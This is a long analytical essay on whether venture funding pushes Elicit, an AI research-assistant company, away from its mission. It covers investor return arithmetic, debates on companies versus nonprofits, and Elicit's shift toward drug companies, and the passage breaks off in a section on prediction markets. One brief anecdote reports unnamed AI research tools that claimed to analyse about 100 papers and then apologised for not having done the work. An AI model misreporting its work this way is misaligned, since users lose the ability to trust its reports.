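When a company issues shares to later investors, earlier investors own a smaller percentage of it. If V is the company's value just after the investment, m the multiple of their money that investors want back, and d the fraction by which later share issues reduce their percentage, the company must eventually be worth mV/(1 − d). The table assumes a tenfold return, 40% dilution and a buyer who pays ten times yearly revenue. These figures are illustrative, and neither Elicit nor its investors have published such targets. Each of the last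 three rows shows how many customers the company would need if all its revenue came from the plan in that row.

| | $100 million includes the new money | $100 million excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Share bought for $22 million | 22% | 18% |
| Share left after 40% dilution | 13.2% | 10.8% |
| Sale price for a tenfold return | $1.67 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed | $167 million | $203 million |
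| Pro subscribers, at $588 a year | 283,000 | 346,000 |
| Scale subscribers, at $2,748 a year | 61,000 | 74,000 |
| Enterprise contracts, at an assumed $100,000 a year | 1,670 | 2,030 |

Elicit's *Pricing* lists the two subscription prices, along with cheaper plans starting at $132 a year. Enterprise customers negotiate their own price, so the $100,000 is a guess.

Elicit had more than 400,000 users a month when it announced the round. To reach the target through Pro subscriptions alone, it would need at least 71% of those users to subscribe. If a more plausible 5% of users paid, it would need roughly 5.7 to 6.9 million users a month.

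At the same 5%, 400,000 users would bring in about $11.8 million a year. With costs of $10 million, that would be a healthy small business, and a nonprofit with the same revenue and costs could keep its tool running without donors. But the investors' 22% share of the profit would come to about $390,000 a year, or less than 2% of the $22 million they invested. If someone bought the company for ten times its revenue, the investors would get back about $26 million. A Sequoia partner testified in the Trados case that Sequoia's own investors don't hand over their money for ten or twelve years to earn 10%, which they could get from an index fund.

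Revenue would have to grow by about 70% a year to get from $11.8 million to $167 million in five years. At 25% a year, reaching $167 million would take almost twelve years.

The assumption of 40% dilution may be a little high. In more than 1,000 recent rounds at software companies, the median company sold 12% of its shares in its Series B (the round after the one Elicit raised), just under 10% in its Series C and 8% in its Series D (Walker, 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). Those three rounds would dilute earlier investors by about 27%, and the lower target price would fall to about $1.4 billion, though issuing shares to new staff would raise it again. The revenue multiple makes a bigger difference. If buyers pay only five times revenue, as they might for a slow-growing company, every customer number in the table doubles.

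Even a tenfold return on one investment might not repay a whole fund. F4 Fund puts Footwork's second fund at $225 million. If a fund of that size had supplied half of Elicit's $22 million, a sale of the company at $1.67 billion would return $110 million, less than half of what the fund had raised. Elicit would have to sell for about $3.4 billion for this investment alone to repay the fund.

A company in a hurry to grow will also listen closely to large organisations, because one $100,000 contract brings in as much as 170 Pro subscribers. *Elicit Pricing 2026* (2026), from the price-comparison site CostBench, reports a median contract of $1,249 a year across 86 purchases. The sample is small, but it suggests that the typical buyer is still one person or a small team. Elicit's Enterprise plan can screen 40,000 papers, compared with 5,000 on the Pro plan, and is the only one advertised as accurate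 enough for PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. When it announced the round, Elicit said it would expand beyond academic research and help organisations across industries make decisions. Its founders may well have wanted to do this anyway, but the valuation would have been hard to justify without it.

Founders have some control over this through the valuation, V. A high valuation lets them keep more of the company but also raises the sale price that would satisfy investors. On the same assumptions, a company that raised $2 million at a $10 million valuation could give its investors a tenfold return by selling for about $170 million.

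### The case for starting a company anyway

In July 2026 Carol N and Austin of Manifund argued that people who want AI to go well too often start a nonprofit by default. Companies can become much larger, they wrote, because they can sell shares and reinvest their revenue. Customers give them quick feedback, and they can attract staff with shares and market salaries. They also argued that if funding for AI safety grows a hundredfold, the number of good grantmakers can't grow with it, so the field needs a way to allocate money that doesn't depend on them. They added that successful founders can later become donors, as Moskovitz did.

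They don't think profit proves that a company is doing good, since a company can also profit by selling addictive products or harming outsiders. They see revenue as a useful proxy for the good a company does, but warn that investors may treat it as the goal.

Donations, however, have a 59% tax advantage. Carol N and Austin think that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth "way more". On average, such a chance raises an organisation's size by 90%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. That is more than 59%, but not by a great deal, and it assumes that a company ten times larger does ten times as much good. If growth brought in customers whose work mattered only half as much to the mission, the average gain would be 40%, less than the tax advantage. The bet is worth taking only if the larger company does at least about 69% as much good per unit of size as it did before.

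Ben Stewart, who works for the philanthropic organisation Longview but was writing in a personal capacity, raised the same worry more generally in an exchange under Manifund's essay. He accepted that founders should consider companies, but argued that profit and impact both have extreme distributions, so an excellent result in either usually takes an obsessive founder, and nobody can be obsessed with two goals at once. In his view, the companies that do best financially will seldom be the ones that do the most good, and customers who can pay a lot are usually not the people who most need help. He added that a company that does a lot of good but makes mediocre profits could probably have been a nonprofit.

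The most profitable companies may not have the most impact, even if profit and impact are correlated. In a made-up example where both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.5, companies in the top 1% by profit would average only about the top 9% by impact. With a correlation of 0.9, they would average around the top 1%. Nobody has measured the real correlation for epistemic tools. Stewart also concedes that impact is probably less skewed than profit, and that there will be exceptions.

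He also thought that the expected large increase in donations weakens the case for companies, because grants could become larger and faster. On the shortage of grantmakers, he roughly estimated that venture capital firms invest $4–8 million a year per employee, compared with about $5.9 million at Coefficient Giving. If that is right, venture capital handles so much more money mainly because it employs far more people, which philanthropy could also do.

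Austin replied that companies are much better at recording who deserves credit. A founder who builds something valuable owns shares in it and can use the proceeds to back other projects, whereas the founder of a successful charity depends on grantmakers agreeing that it succeeded. Austin also doubted that philanthropy would get faster. Two of Austin's own projects had waited for weeks or months while each potential funder asked why another wasn't paying, whereas venture funders compete to get into a good round.

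Stewart agreed that companies reward extreme success much better, but not that pay is a good measure of credit. A chief executive may earn vastly more than engineers who contributed more, because the board sets pay by judging profit. He also pointed out that charities can pay well, as the Gates Foundation does by paying its head $1.7 million a year. Carol N then asked whether money was what held grantmakers back. If they are slow because they fear funding something harmful or mediocre, more money won't speed them up. Stewart thought this worry was reasonable but remained fairly optimistic.

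Carol N's question seems apt for epistemic tools. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund while applicants were still waiting for answers and its AI safety budget was growing. The argument about talent is also strong, because the builders of these tools compete for engineers with AI companies that offer shares. Scale matters for a literature assistant, since its developers can write the search software once and offer it to every hospital and university.

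The argument about feedback is sound but limited, because the feedback comes from customers and selling shares adds nothing to it. A nonprofit that sells subscriptions learns just as fast from cancellations. Customers also can't complain about problems they don't notice, such as papers missing from Elicit's results.

Stewart's main argument applies more to some tools than others. A company selling forecasts can get rich partly by being right, but the results of strategic decisions are hard to check, so the most profitable tool for making them could be the most flattering one. Literature assistants are somewhere in between. Drug companies and guideline panels want much the same product, but a company that needs $167 million a year may have to find customers well beyond them. That is a stronger reason to avoid venture capital than to avoid being a company. A company funded by subscriptions,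 with no outside shareholders, only has to cover its costs, although it may grow too slowly to compete with funded rivals.

### When investors press hardest

Investors have the most influence when a company needs something from them, and a young company usually needs another round of funding, which many never get. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* reports that only about 14–17% of companies reach a Series A, the first large round, within two years of their initial "seed" funding. The figure was around 30% in the boom years.

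Even a fast-growing company may fail to raise venture money. Walker recounts how an investor publicly turned down a founder whose yearly revenue was going from $1.5 million to $5 million, saying that this was no longer enough for a Series A. Walker found this defensible, because the investor is looking for the rare company that can pay back a whole fund and has already met several others growing at that rate. Builders of AI tools have an advantage at the moment, since AI companies received more than 60% of the venture money raised by companies on Carta's platform in early 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). But this also means that investors will compare a claim checker with some of the fastest-growing companies in history.

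The pressure to show growth starts well before a company asks investors for money. A team with 18 months of cash might have to choose between testing how many studies its search misses and adding a feature that attracts new users. Only the feature will improve the growth chart it shows investors next year, so the team may drop the test without any investor asking it to.

If growth falls short, investors who wanted a gamble at the start may later insist on a safe sale. Venture funds nearly always buy preferred shares, which usually give them the right to a fixed sum from any sale before founders and staff with ordinary shares receive anything. In an example Laster borrows from two professors, investors have a right to the first $50 million from a sale, and a buyer offers $45 million today. If the company carries on, it is equally likely to be worth $90 million or nothing in a year. The investors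 would get $45 million by selling now but an average of only $25 million by waiting. Ordinary shareholders would do better to wait, since they would get an average of $20 million instead of nothing.

This is roughly the conflict in the Trados case. Trados, a maker of translation software, took venture money in 2000. Its revenue rose from $13.9 million that year to $24.8 million in 2003. In 2003 revenue grew by 25% and the company met its budget, but it was still losing money. A Sequoia partner on the board praised its progress in a report to colleagues, but expected Sequoia to recover only part of its investment. In April 2004, after a larger loss than planned, the board dismissed the chief executive and started looking for a buyer. It later promised the managers a share of the proceeds of any sale, even if ordinary shareholders got nothing.

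In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million under their plan, the preferred shareholders received $52.2 million, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. Laster found that six of the seven directors were not independent and that they had not followed a fair process. But he ruled for the directors, because under the company's business plan the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale either.

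Laster notes that venture funds routinely sell even profitable companies if they are growing too slowly, because a partner's time is worth more elsewhere. People in the industry call such companies "zombies" or "the living dead". A slow-growing literature assistant with loyal users and a small profit would be one of them. A sale wouldn't necessarily hurt those users, but it would give the buyer control of the ranking system, the prices and the stated mission. Investors who lack the votes for a sale may be able to force one through contract terms. Financier Worldwide's *Delaware Court of Chancery discusses ‘exit rights’ in venture-backed companies* lists several, including drag-along rights, which oblige other shareholders to join a sale, and redemption rights, which let investors demand that the company buy back their shares.

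### What mission-aligned investors change

Manifund advises founders to look for investors who share their mission. With the same assumptions as before, and a $100 million valuation that includes the new money, investors who accept a lower return of three times their money need Elicit to sell for $500 million. That takes $50 million in yearly revenue, or about 85,000 Pro subscribers instead of 283,000. Investors who only want their money back need about 28,000 subscribers. Aligned investors can also wait longer, vote against a bad buyer, and fund another year of work when revenue is flat but the tool is demonstrably helping people make better decisions.

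Investors' support for the mission helps less if they still need the usual return. Most fund managers invest other people's money and have promised to return it within a set time, whatever they think about good reasoning. Stewart says the conflict between profit and impact applies to impact investing "with little changed". Elicit's announcement describes the return of three earlier investors, Fifty Years, Basis Set and Mythos, as a sign of their conviction in its mission. They may be sincere, but investing in a company they expect to grow doesn't show what they would do if the mission reduced their returns.

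The first investors also lose influence as the company sells new shares. Dilution of 40% shrinks a 22% stake to 13%, and the new shareholders may care only about the return. A founder can learn more by asking investors when they have to repay their own backers, and what they would do with a useful, profitable company that had stopped growing, than by asking whether they believe in the mission.

Charitable money is the easiest to give without a deadline, because donors don't expect it back. Austin would like most new AI safety organisations to be companies, with charities among their shareholders. Large foundations would then pay for good results after the fact, much as in an impact market. For a literature assistant, they would have to judge how much each guideline had improved and how much of the improvement was due to the tool. Austin admits this would take teams of skilled grantmakers.

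Another commenter on the essay, Andrew Mazzotta, asked whether donors could give a company its first money and let the founders keep full ownership. That would remove the pressure from investors at the start, but the founders could still sell shares to an ordinary venture fund the following year unless the donors had attached conditions to the gift.

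## How paying customers changed Elicit

Elicit's developers changed its main purpose twice while donations still funded them, so investors can't be responsible for every change that came later. The work began at Ought, a nonprofit lab founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, now Elicit's chief executive. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a podcast interview from April 2024, he recalls wanting to build tools that help people reason. He considered a startup, but the technology seemed too immature, and he thought a university couldn't hire the engineers he needed. A nonprofit could do research until the technology was ready. Jungwon Byun, now the chief operating officer, joined him a few years later.

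### From human experiments to literature review

Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that a person or machine can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, for instance, a system might ask whether the study used a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, then what one of those paragraphs says. Language models couldn't do this well in 2018, so Ought had people take the AI's place. One participant read a whole text, and another, who could read only 650 characters of it (roughly 100 words), judged the first one's work (Ought, 2019). This imitated a future in which an AI system has read far more than the person checking it. Ought (2019) reported that more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments.

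The experiments ended in late 2019. They had been hard to learn from, the team explained in Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 question session on the Effective Altruism Forum. When one failed, the team couldn't tell whether factored cognition didn't work or they had picked the wrong task to test it on. Building a product for real users would at least show which tasks mattered.

Elicit began in 2020 as a forecasting tool. A user could break a question into parts, add notes and rough probabilities, and see the curve they implied. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) names intelligence agencies, charities and Open Philanthropy among those who could benefit from such forecasts. Ought also wanted to help people who couldn't afford trained forecasters. It planned for the software to suggest more of the reasoning over time, with the user checking it.

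After a few months, the team concluded that people struggled more with the research behind a good forecast than with expressing their beliefs as probabilities. Ought put up a nearly empty web page for a general research assistant, with a form asking people why they were signing up, and they overwhelmingly answered literature review. Byun told Latent Space that the team had considered literature review at the beginning, but it sounded hard and they expected many others to build tools for it. They tried it anyway, aiming to release a feature every week and double their users every month. Stuhlmüller built the first prototype in a weekend, and its answers were so often irrelevant that the team printed them out and hung them on the wall as a source of "constant shame".

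Neither change was mission drift in the sense used here, because the new users paid nothing. The move away from forecasting also followed evidence about what stopped people from forecasting well. But the sign-up forms showed only what people wanted. Ought had also adopted the startup habit of trying to double its users every month, although it had no investor.

By August 2022 Ought had ten staff, and about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. The team said the product and the research mostly helped each other, but not always. A useful feature might teach them nothing about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and the best fix for a product problem might simply be a larger model. They had to manage this tension actively. Elicit was a for-profit by September 2023, but in August 2022 the team imagined they would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were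 a for-profit".

That remark was about balancing a product with alignment research and wasn't a prediction about customers. In the same session, the team said it was trying out donations from users and might later sell research organisations a way to run Elicit on their own documents. So the idea of searching clients' documents, which now looks like a typical demand of large companies, predates the company.

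### The first subscribers

In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation and raised $9 million from investors, more than twice the $3.8 million in donations that Ought had once announced. The new company kept the mission of scaling up good reasoning, "starting with researchers". It had 200,000 monthly users, 20 times as many as 13 months earlier. The release of ChatGPT during those 13 months probably helped. Over the next 17 months, with venture money, the number of users only doubled. Employees of the drug companies Genentech and Novartis were already using Elicit, and a former chief executive of Novartis was one of the investors.

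Many venture capitalists had told the founders that researchers have no money and suggested building a legal assistant instead. Stuhlmüller and Byun turned down that richer market, which is some evidence that the mission limited what they would sell. But their answer to the investors was also commercial. Stuhlmüller argued that research and development is a large part of the economy, so making it faster must be worth a lot. Much of that money is in companies with laboratories, so his argument was already a reason to sell to the drug industry.

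The first paid plan, Elicit Plus, cost $12 a month or $120 a year. Subscribers could export their results, summarise more papers at once and switch on a "high-accuracy mode", according to an email from Elicit. Four months after launch, Elicit was earning revenue at a rate of $1 million a year. If all of it came from this plan, Elicit had about 7,000 to 8,300 subscribers, or around 4% of its monthly users.

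Selling accuracy is awkward for a company that wants to improve everyone's reasoning, because free users got less reliable data from the same papers. Elicit later stopped reserving higher accuracy for paying users. The update log of Elicit (2026) has an entry called "High Accuracy for All" from May 2025, three months after the company raised $22 million in its next funding round.

In the 2024 interview, Byun promised that Elicit would be "opinionated about how we make money" and expected little conflict, because a product that didn't help people discover the truth wouldn't earn anything. That is partly right, since a researcher who catches the software inventing a result will probably cancel. But a researcher who gets an incomplete search may still be satisfied and renew.

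Elicit's move toward drug companies also began before the large funding round, so investors didn't start it, though they may have sped it up. In March 2024, when the company had 12 people, it published a guide to using its software for health economics. Eleven months later, it announced that it would expand beyond academic research. It then published guides to drug development in March and June 2025 and added a search of 545,000 clinical trials in July.

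### The April 2026 investor update

Stuhlmüller explained the strategy to investors in April 2026 and published part of the explanation as Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026). He wrote that AI might match the human researchers at leading AI companies by around 2030, and that society was not on track to handle the risks in time. People would need help making decisions about those risks, he wrote, but AI was improving most slowly at this kind of work because developers can't check a strategy as easily as a security flaw.

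Elicit's technical answer is to turn hard-to-verify tasks into ones that are easier to verify. The software splits up a question, records where each claim came from and checks that the answers are consistent. This is close to what Ought tried with human participants, and Stuhlmüller calls it in a way the easy part. It is harder to grow fast enough to matter while still working towards the mission.

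He sets three conditions for the problems Elicit works on first: they need "good revenue potential", they should matter in their own right, and they have to be similar or adjacent to the problems Elicit ultimately cares about. A tool for writing advertisements would meet only the revenue condition. Free advice for a small country's climate ministry might meet all of them except revenue.

The revenue condition is a particular problem for this mission. As Stuhlmüller writes, "organizations like to buy things that have clean measurable payoffs", and hard-to-verify tasks rarely have them. A hospital can count the hours that a faster literature search saves. If the same software helped a minister avoid a bad policy, nobody would see the harm it prevented, and the ministry would struggle to justify the licence. Important decisions also tend to happen in regulated settings, where buyers want security,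 logs and a visible chain of reasoning.

Elicit tried various fields and found the best fit in health economics. Health economics departments at drug companies estimate how much illness a disease causes, what it costs, and whether a new drug is worth its price. They combine published trials with insurance claims, health records and indirect comparisons between drugs that nobody has tested against each other. The work is valuable, matters to patients and cannot be checked quickly, so it meets Stuhlmüller's conditions unusually well. By April 2026 Elicit had agreements with about six of the 20 largest drug companies.

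The first problem Stuhlmüller lists with the choice is that much of the work is persuasion, since the drug company wants the authorities to agree that its drug is worth buying. In an invented example, a drug costs $30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives patients an extra half a year of healthy life on average. That is $60,000 per healthy year, too much for an authority that pays up to $50,000. If the company can defend a set of studies that show a gain of three quarters of a year, the cost per healthy year falls to $40,000 and the authority pays. A better research tool helps the company find the true figure, but it also helps it find studies that support the figure it needs.

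Stuhlmüller suggests that Elicit could also help regulators, so that each side pushes the other to reason better. This could work well, because an official with the same software could look for studies a company left out. But both sides would need the software, and an agency that reviews hundreds of drugs on a fixed budget may be slower to buy it than a company with one drug worth billions.

Another flaw is that health economics isn't central to managing the AI transition, though it has some relevance to AI-assisted biological threats. Stuhlmüller doesn't think any field would be best on every count and expects Elicit to need several. The last flaw is that even these questions rest on clinical data, so they are easier than the hardest decisions in geopolitics or AI governance. He thinks this is probably an advantage because it makes the problem more tractable.

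Chief executives rarely tell investors that their company's best market is some distance from its purpose. This admission makes the update more believable and means that Elicit's leaders could at least recognise drift, but it does little to prevent it. Elicit plans to finish proving the product in health economics while expanding into policy, government and other industries earlier "than would feel right in more normal times". Stuhlmüller adds that this will take a lot of money, which for now has to come from investors or from customers like the drug companies.

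### How a customer's needs become features

Enterprise search lets a company's staff search its internal documents together with outside sources. A customer's reasonable requests can lead Elicit to build it, even though Elicit didn't set out to. For example, ten people at a drug company might be preparing to launch an asthma drug and want help reviewing the evidence.

Drug companies have a budget. Elicit lists two sets of prices, and the lower set is presumably for academics, who get a discount. Ten industry seats on Scale, the team plan, cost $27,480 a year, while ten academics on the discounted Pro plan would bring in $4,680. A drug company is therefore worth nearly six times as much for the same number of users, which gives Elicit good reason to talk to it. By late April 2026, Elicit had held more than 500 conversations with top drug companies and outside advisers, according to its blog.

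The asthma team can't buy anything until the company's security department approves it. Elicit obtained a SOC 2 Type II certification in October 2025, for which an outside auditor examined whether its security controls worked over a period of time. Its Enterprise plan also lets staff log in with their employer's accounts and offers single tenancy, a separate installation for one client. None of this helps Elicit find more papers, but without it the tool may never reach the people who would use it.

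The team then wants to include the company's own unpublished trials, which may be the best evidence on the drug, so the software has to read internal documents. It also has to cover competitors, because the value of a new asthma drug depends on what rival drugs do and cost, and little of that is in academic journals. When Elicit (2025) launched its research agents in December 2025, it cited mapping "competitive landscapes" from press releases and company announcements as a reason to go beyond systematic reviews. Its launch email lists company filings, vendors' websites and American drug labels among the new sources.

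Finally, the asthma team has to share its results with colleagues who never use Elicit. In August 2026 Elicit introduced a research agent that produces slides and documents as well as reports. In September it gave organisations on the Scale and Enterprise plans shared projects and sessions in which several people can work with the agent at once. By this point the team has something like an office suite combined with a very good library. Each step made sense, and nobody ever had to choose office software over better reasoning.

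The downside is mostly what Elicit doesn't build. A drug company will ask specifically for client logins and may refuse to buy Elicit without them, whereas a student may not think to ask for a test of whether reports mislead people about weak evidence.

But some of the industry's demands improve reasoning. Regulated companies need to show why they excluded each study, so Elicit added exclusion reasons and supporting quotes in April 2026, which guideline panels also need. Drug companies also want a process that runs as promised. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a podcast interview from later that year, Stuhlmüller describes asking several AI research tools to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many papers they had analysed, he got apologies for not having done the work. Elicit runs each step as a fixed procedure so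 that the 9,999th paper gets the same treatment as the fifth. Ought was already interested in checking the process as well as the answer, and drug companies will pay for that.

Byun argues in the same interview that drug companies shouldn't build their own systematic-review software, because they all have to follow nearly the same rules and designing software isn't their strength. If so, Elicit's strongest position is in careful, auditable reviews, which gives it a commercial reason not to become a general office tool.

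### The six signs applied

The table compares Elicit around the time of the spin-out with Elicit in late 2026, using the six signs of drift.

| Sign | 2022 to early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Scale up good reasoning, starting with researchers | Radically improve reasoning, especially for high-stakes decisions |
| Paying users | None at first, then individual subscribers | Individuals, universities and about seven of the top 20 life sciences companies |
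| Uses | Dissertations, peer reviews, grant proposals | Also choosing drug targets, designing trials and defending drug prices |
| Tuning | Fewer invented claims in summaries | More complete reviews, and better drug-development decisions |
| Price and free access | Free in 2022; then $120 a year for Plus, with limited free credits | Free search, summaries and chat; paid plans from $132 to $2,748 a year |
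| Public research | Experiments on reasoning, essays and open-source code | Mostly evaluations of Elicit's own product |

The mission has changed least. The newer wording puts more weight on decisions and less on researchers, which suits drug company executives, but Ought had always cared about decisions. In the 2022 question session, it said it wanted AI to support reasoning about long-term outcomes, policy, alignment research and the deployment of AI. It didn't list drug prices, but people were already using Elicit for work outside that list, such as dissertations.

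The paying users have clearly changed, but outsiders can't tell by how much because Elicit publishes no breakdown of its revenue. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that academics and individuals are still the largest group of users. Some universities pay on their behalf, and OSU Libraries' *Elicit* shows that Oregon State is one of them. If each of the seven large companies paid the $100,000 assumed earlier for an enterprise contract, together they would bring in $700,000 a year, less than subscriptions alone did in early 2024. At $1 million each, they might well be the main source of income.

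Elicit's uses have shifted further than the April update suggests. Byun said that Elicit's biggest concentration of work in the life sciences was in early-stage research, where biologists look for drug targets and rank thousands of genes. This lessens the problem of persuasion, because a biologist who fools herself about a target wastes years of her own company's money. But it also takes Elicit deeper into the drug industry. There is less evidence of the planned move into policy. Elicit's home page lists policy and government as one of seven industries, and in February 2025 the company described how a user had informed German education policy. Since the update, Elicit has announced work on drug development and a guest article by a Pfizer director on its blog, but no government customer.

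Commercial pressure may have helped Elicit tune its search. Lau and Golder found in early 2025 that Elicit missed about 60% of eligible studies. In May 2026 Elicit reported that its search found 95% of eligible studies across 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. The tests used different reviews, so better software may not explain the whole difference. Still, Elicit added search features such as keyword queries for people doing systematic reviews, many of whom have to satisfy a regulator or a journal.

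Elicit's newer target, BioDecisionBench, is narrower. Elicit released it in August 2026 to test how well AI systems reason about high-stakes decisions in the drug industry. Elicit's agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting. The release notes also describe models as "trained on" the benchmark, which would make the comparison unfair if literally true. Either way, the benchmark gives Elicit a reason to get better at drug companies' decisions in particular.

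Prices have risen most for companies. In 2025 Elicit charged $499 a year for Pro and $780 a seat for its Team plan. Pro now costs $588, or $468 at the academic rate, which nonprofits can also use. Scale, which seems to have replaced Team, costs $2,748, or $1,068 at the academic rate. A corporate team therefore pays about 3.5 times as much per seat as before, while an academic with a Pro plan pays 6% less. If drug companies' money is keeping the software cheap for universities, this is close to the YMCA's defence of its upscale branches.

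People who are neither academics nor companies may have lost out. The $132 Plus plan appears only in the cheaper price list, so a parent researching a child's rare disease, one of the users Byun mentioned in 2024, may have to choose between the free version and paying $588 a year.

The free version has mostly become more generous. In July 2024, Elicit replaced limited free credits with unlimited paper search, chat and summaries covering four papers at a time, and data extraction from ten uploaded papers a month. The extraction limit rose to 20 in 2025. By early 2026, Elicit's free plan let users chat with as many papers as they wanted, but Elicit listed data extraction from uploaded papers only for Pro and above. Elicit now gives away most of the reading and charges for the systematic work, which best protects a careful user against missing something.

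Public research is the clearest loss. Ought published a technical report on its experiments in judging arguments step by step, and released reusable code, including a forecasting library and a tool for inspecting a language model's steps. Elicit still publishes essays on reasoning, such as one on why AI models are poor at planning, but most of its recent technical posts measure its own search, reviews or agent, often against rivals. These posts help buyers, and an evaluation of 994 reviews helps anyone deciding whether to trust the software, but a company that only wanted to sell more subscriptions would also publish them.

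### A stepping stone or a new home

The more favourable of two reasonable readings is that Elicit is learning to handle difficult evidence for paying customers and will take the same methods to governments later. On this reading, the product still makes long chains of reasoning checkable, as Ought wanted. Drug companies fund better search for everyone and force Elicit to keep an accurate record of the software's steps. A grant-funded nonprofit might have served policymakers sooner, but it could have lost its money when a funder closed a programme, as happened in forecasting.

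On the other reading, the change in customers is permanent. Each new drug company makes the next feature for drug companies easier to justify, and staff who know the industry will keep finding more to do there. Policy work is put off year after year because it would always earn less than another contract with a company like Pfizer. Stuhlmüller has recognized part of this danger, telling The Cognitive Revolution that a company that only tries to improve its user metrics is "probably just not going to accomplish" its mission.

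The evidence so far shows a large change in Elicit's customers, but it shows less clearly how serving them would lead to the next ones. It isn't yet enough to call the change lasting. Annual figures for revenue by type of customer would help a lot. If the drug industry's share kept growing after Elicit had hired people to sell to governments, a lasting change would become more likely. Testing Elicit's agent on policy questions outside medicine would show whether its methods carry over. If they don't, success with drug companies won't lead to work in other fields, even if Elicit sincerely plans for it to.

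Selling to regulators would be an even better test of mission drift, because it could cost Elicit money. For example, Elicit could sell health authorities a cheap tool that finds studies missing from drug companies' submissions. Some of its largest customers might dislike this, and a company that had drifted from its mission would find reasons to wait. Selling the tool anyway would be strong evidence that Elicit still chooses what to build based on its mission.

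Stuhlmüller's published plan gives no date or size at which health economics will count as proven. Elicit took about two years to get from the first health economics guide to agreements with six of the top 20 drug companies. At that pace, a second field started in mid-2026 would be about as established by mid-2028, and a third by mid-2030, roughly when Stuhlmüller expects AI to match the researchers who build it. If governments aren't among the main customers by mid-2030, it will be too late for the decisions that the drug work was meant to prepare for.

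## What happened in prediction markets, microfinance and hospitals

Elicit's turn towards drug companies may not be typical. Other organisations with a public purpose have also taken investment or found richer customers, some long enough ago for researchers to measure the results. Forecasting platforms are the most similar to Elicit. Their founders also hoped to help people judge what is true.

### Four forecasting platforms

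On a prediction market, users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. Traders as a group gain nothing, since one trader's winnings are another's losses. According to Econlib, the market is supposed to benefit everyone else, who can read an accurate forecast without risking money. Economists such as Robin Hanson made this argument for years before large exchanges existed, and it inspired Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan.

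Metaculus users enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy instead of betting. Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, which it thought suited its work with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics. Donors have paid for much of that work. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) records a $2.75 million grant from the forecasting programme that has since closed. Metaculus also runs tournaments in which people compete with AI systems, and its spring 2026 cup had more than 1,100 human entrants.

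Manifold, which Austin of Manifund co-founded, is a for-profit company whose users trade with play money. Its early funding came from investors and from donors connected to effective altruism. It added a version with cash prizes in 2024 and dropped it the following year.

Kalshi and Polymarket run prediction markets with real money and are ordinary companies with venture investors. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, approved Kalshi in 2020, and Kalshi introduced sports contracts in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Kalshi Hits $2 Billion Valuation in Paradigm-Led Deal* (2025) reports that Kalshi was valued at $2 billion in June 2025. Sixteen months later, Sequoia and the fund manager Wellington led a round that valued it at $40 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026).

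The CFTC barred Polymarket from the United States in 2022. Polymarket returned by buying a licensed exchange for $112 million, according to the analytics company Blask. In October 2025, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket, according to The Block's *Kalshi secures $1 billion in latest funding at $11 billion valuation*.

Kalshi and Polymarket don't have to take the other side of their customers' bets, which protects them from losing money on a surprising result, as Roberts (2026) points out in *How much is Kalshi really worth?* They earn fees on trades, so their income depends on trading volume, whether or not anyone else learns from the prices. Sacra's *Kalshi at $3.5B/year* estimates that Kalshi keeps about 1.2% of the trading volume on its event contracts and Polymarket about 0.67%, and attributes the gap to Kalshi's concentration in sports.

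### How much of the trading is sport

Sports made up 80% of Kalshi's trading volume and 39% of Polymarket's between July 2024 and spring 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Politics made up 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's. In October and November 2024, during the U.S. presidential election and before Kalshi offered sports, politics accounted for 90% of its volume.

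These percentages need care because Pew counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. This inflates the volume of long shots, especially parlays, which pay only if several things all happen. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, found that parlays made up 61% of Kalshi's $4.89 billion volume on the weekend of 12–13 September, and single sports contracts another 29%. Nearly half of the parlay volume came from combinations of at least 11 outcomes. A week later, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, long-shot parlays made up 38% of a record day's trading, or about $1.1 billion, but buyers had staked only $4.1 million on them, just over a third of a cent per contract.

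Revenue would be a better measure, but neither exchange publishes a full breakdown. Kalshi says its markets outside sports now earn more than $1 billion a year. *Valuation Doubles in Half a Year* (Dong, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives that figure alongside total revenue running at more than $4 billion a year in July. The two figures come from different months, and the football World Cup raised the July one. Even so, they suggest that sports brought in roughly three-quarters of Kalshi's revenue at its peak, close to sports' share of trading volume.

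Whichever measure is used, most of this activity does little to inform the public. The market price on a game between Dallas and the New York Giants is a good forecast, but few people who haven't bet on the game have a decision that depends on it.

### Does sports trading pay for the informative markets?

Defenders of the exchanges reply that sports keep the business running. DeFi Rate's *New Report* describes an analysis that calls sports the "flow engine" of prediction markets, because there is always a game on, and expects politics and economics to become the "capital engine". One version of the argument is that sports fees pay for markets on less exciting questions. The other is that people who come to bet on football also start trading on inflation, which makes the inflation price more accurate.

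If the second version is right, trading on public questions should have grown since Kalshi added sports. Elections are a good place to check because Pew has twice measured the money traded on them. The figures below, from Radde (2026), *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, combine the two exchanges.

| Contest | 2024 elections | 2026 elections | 2026 as a multiple of 2024 |
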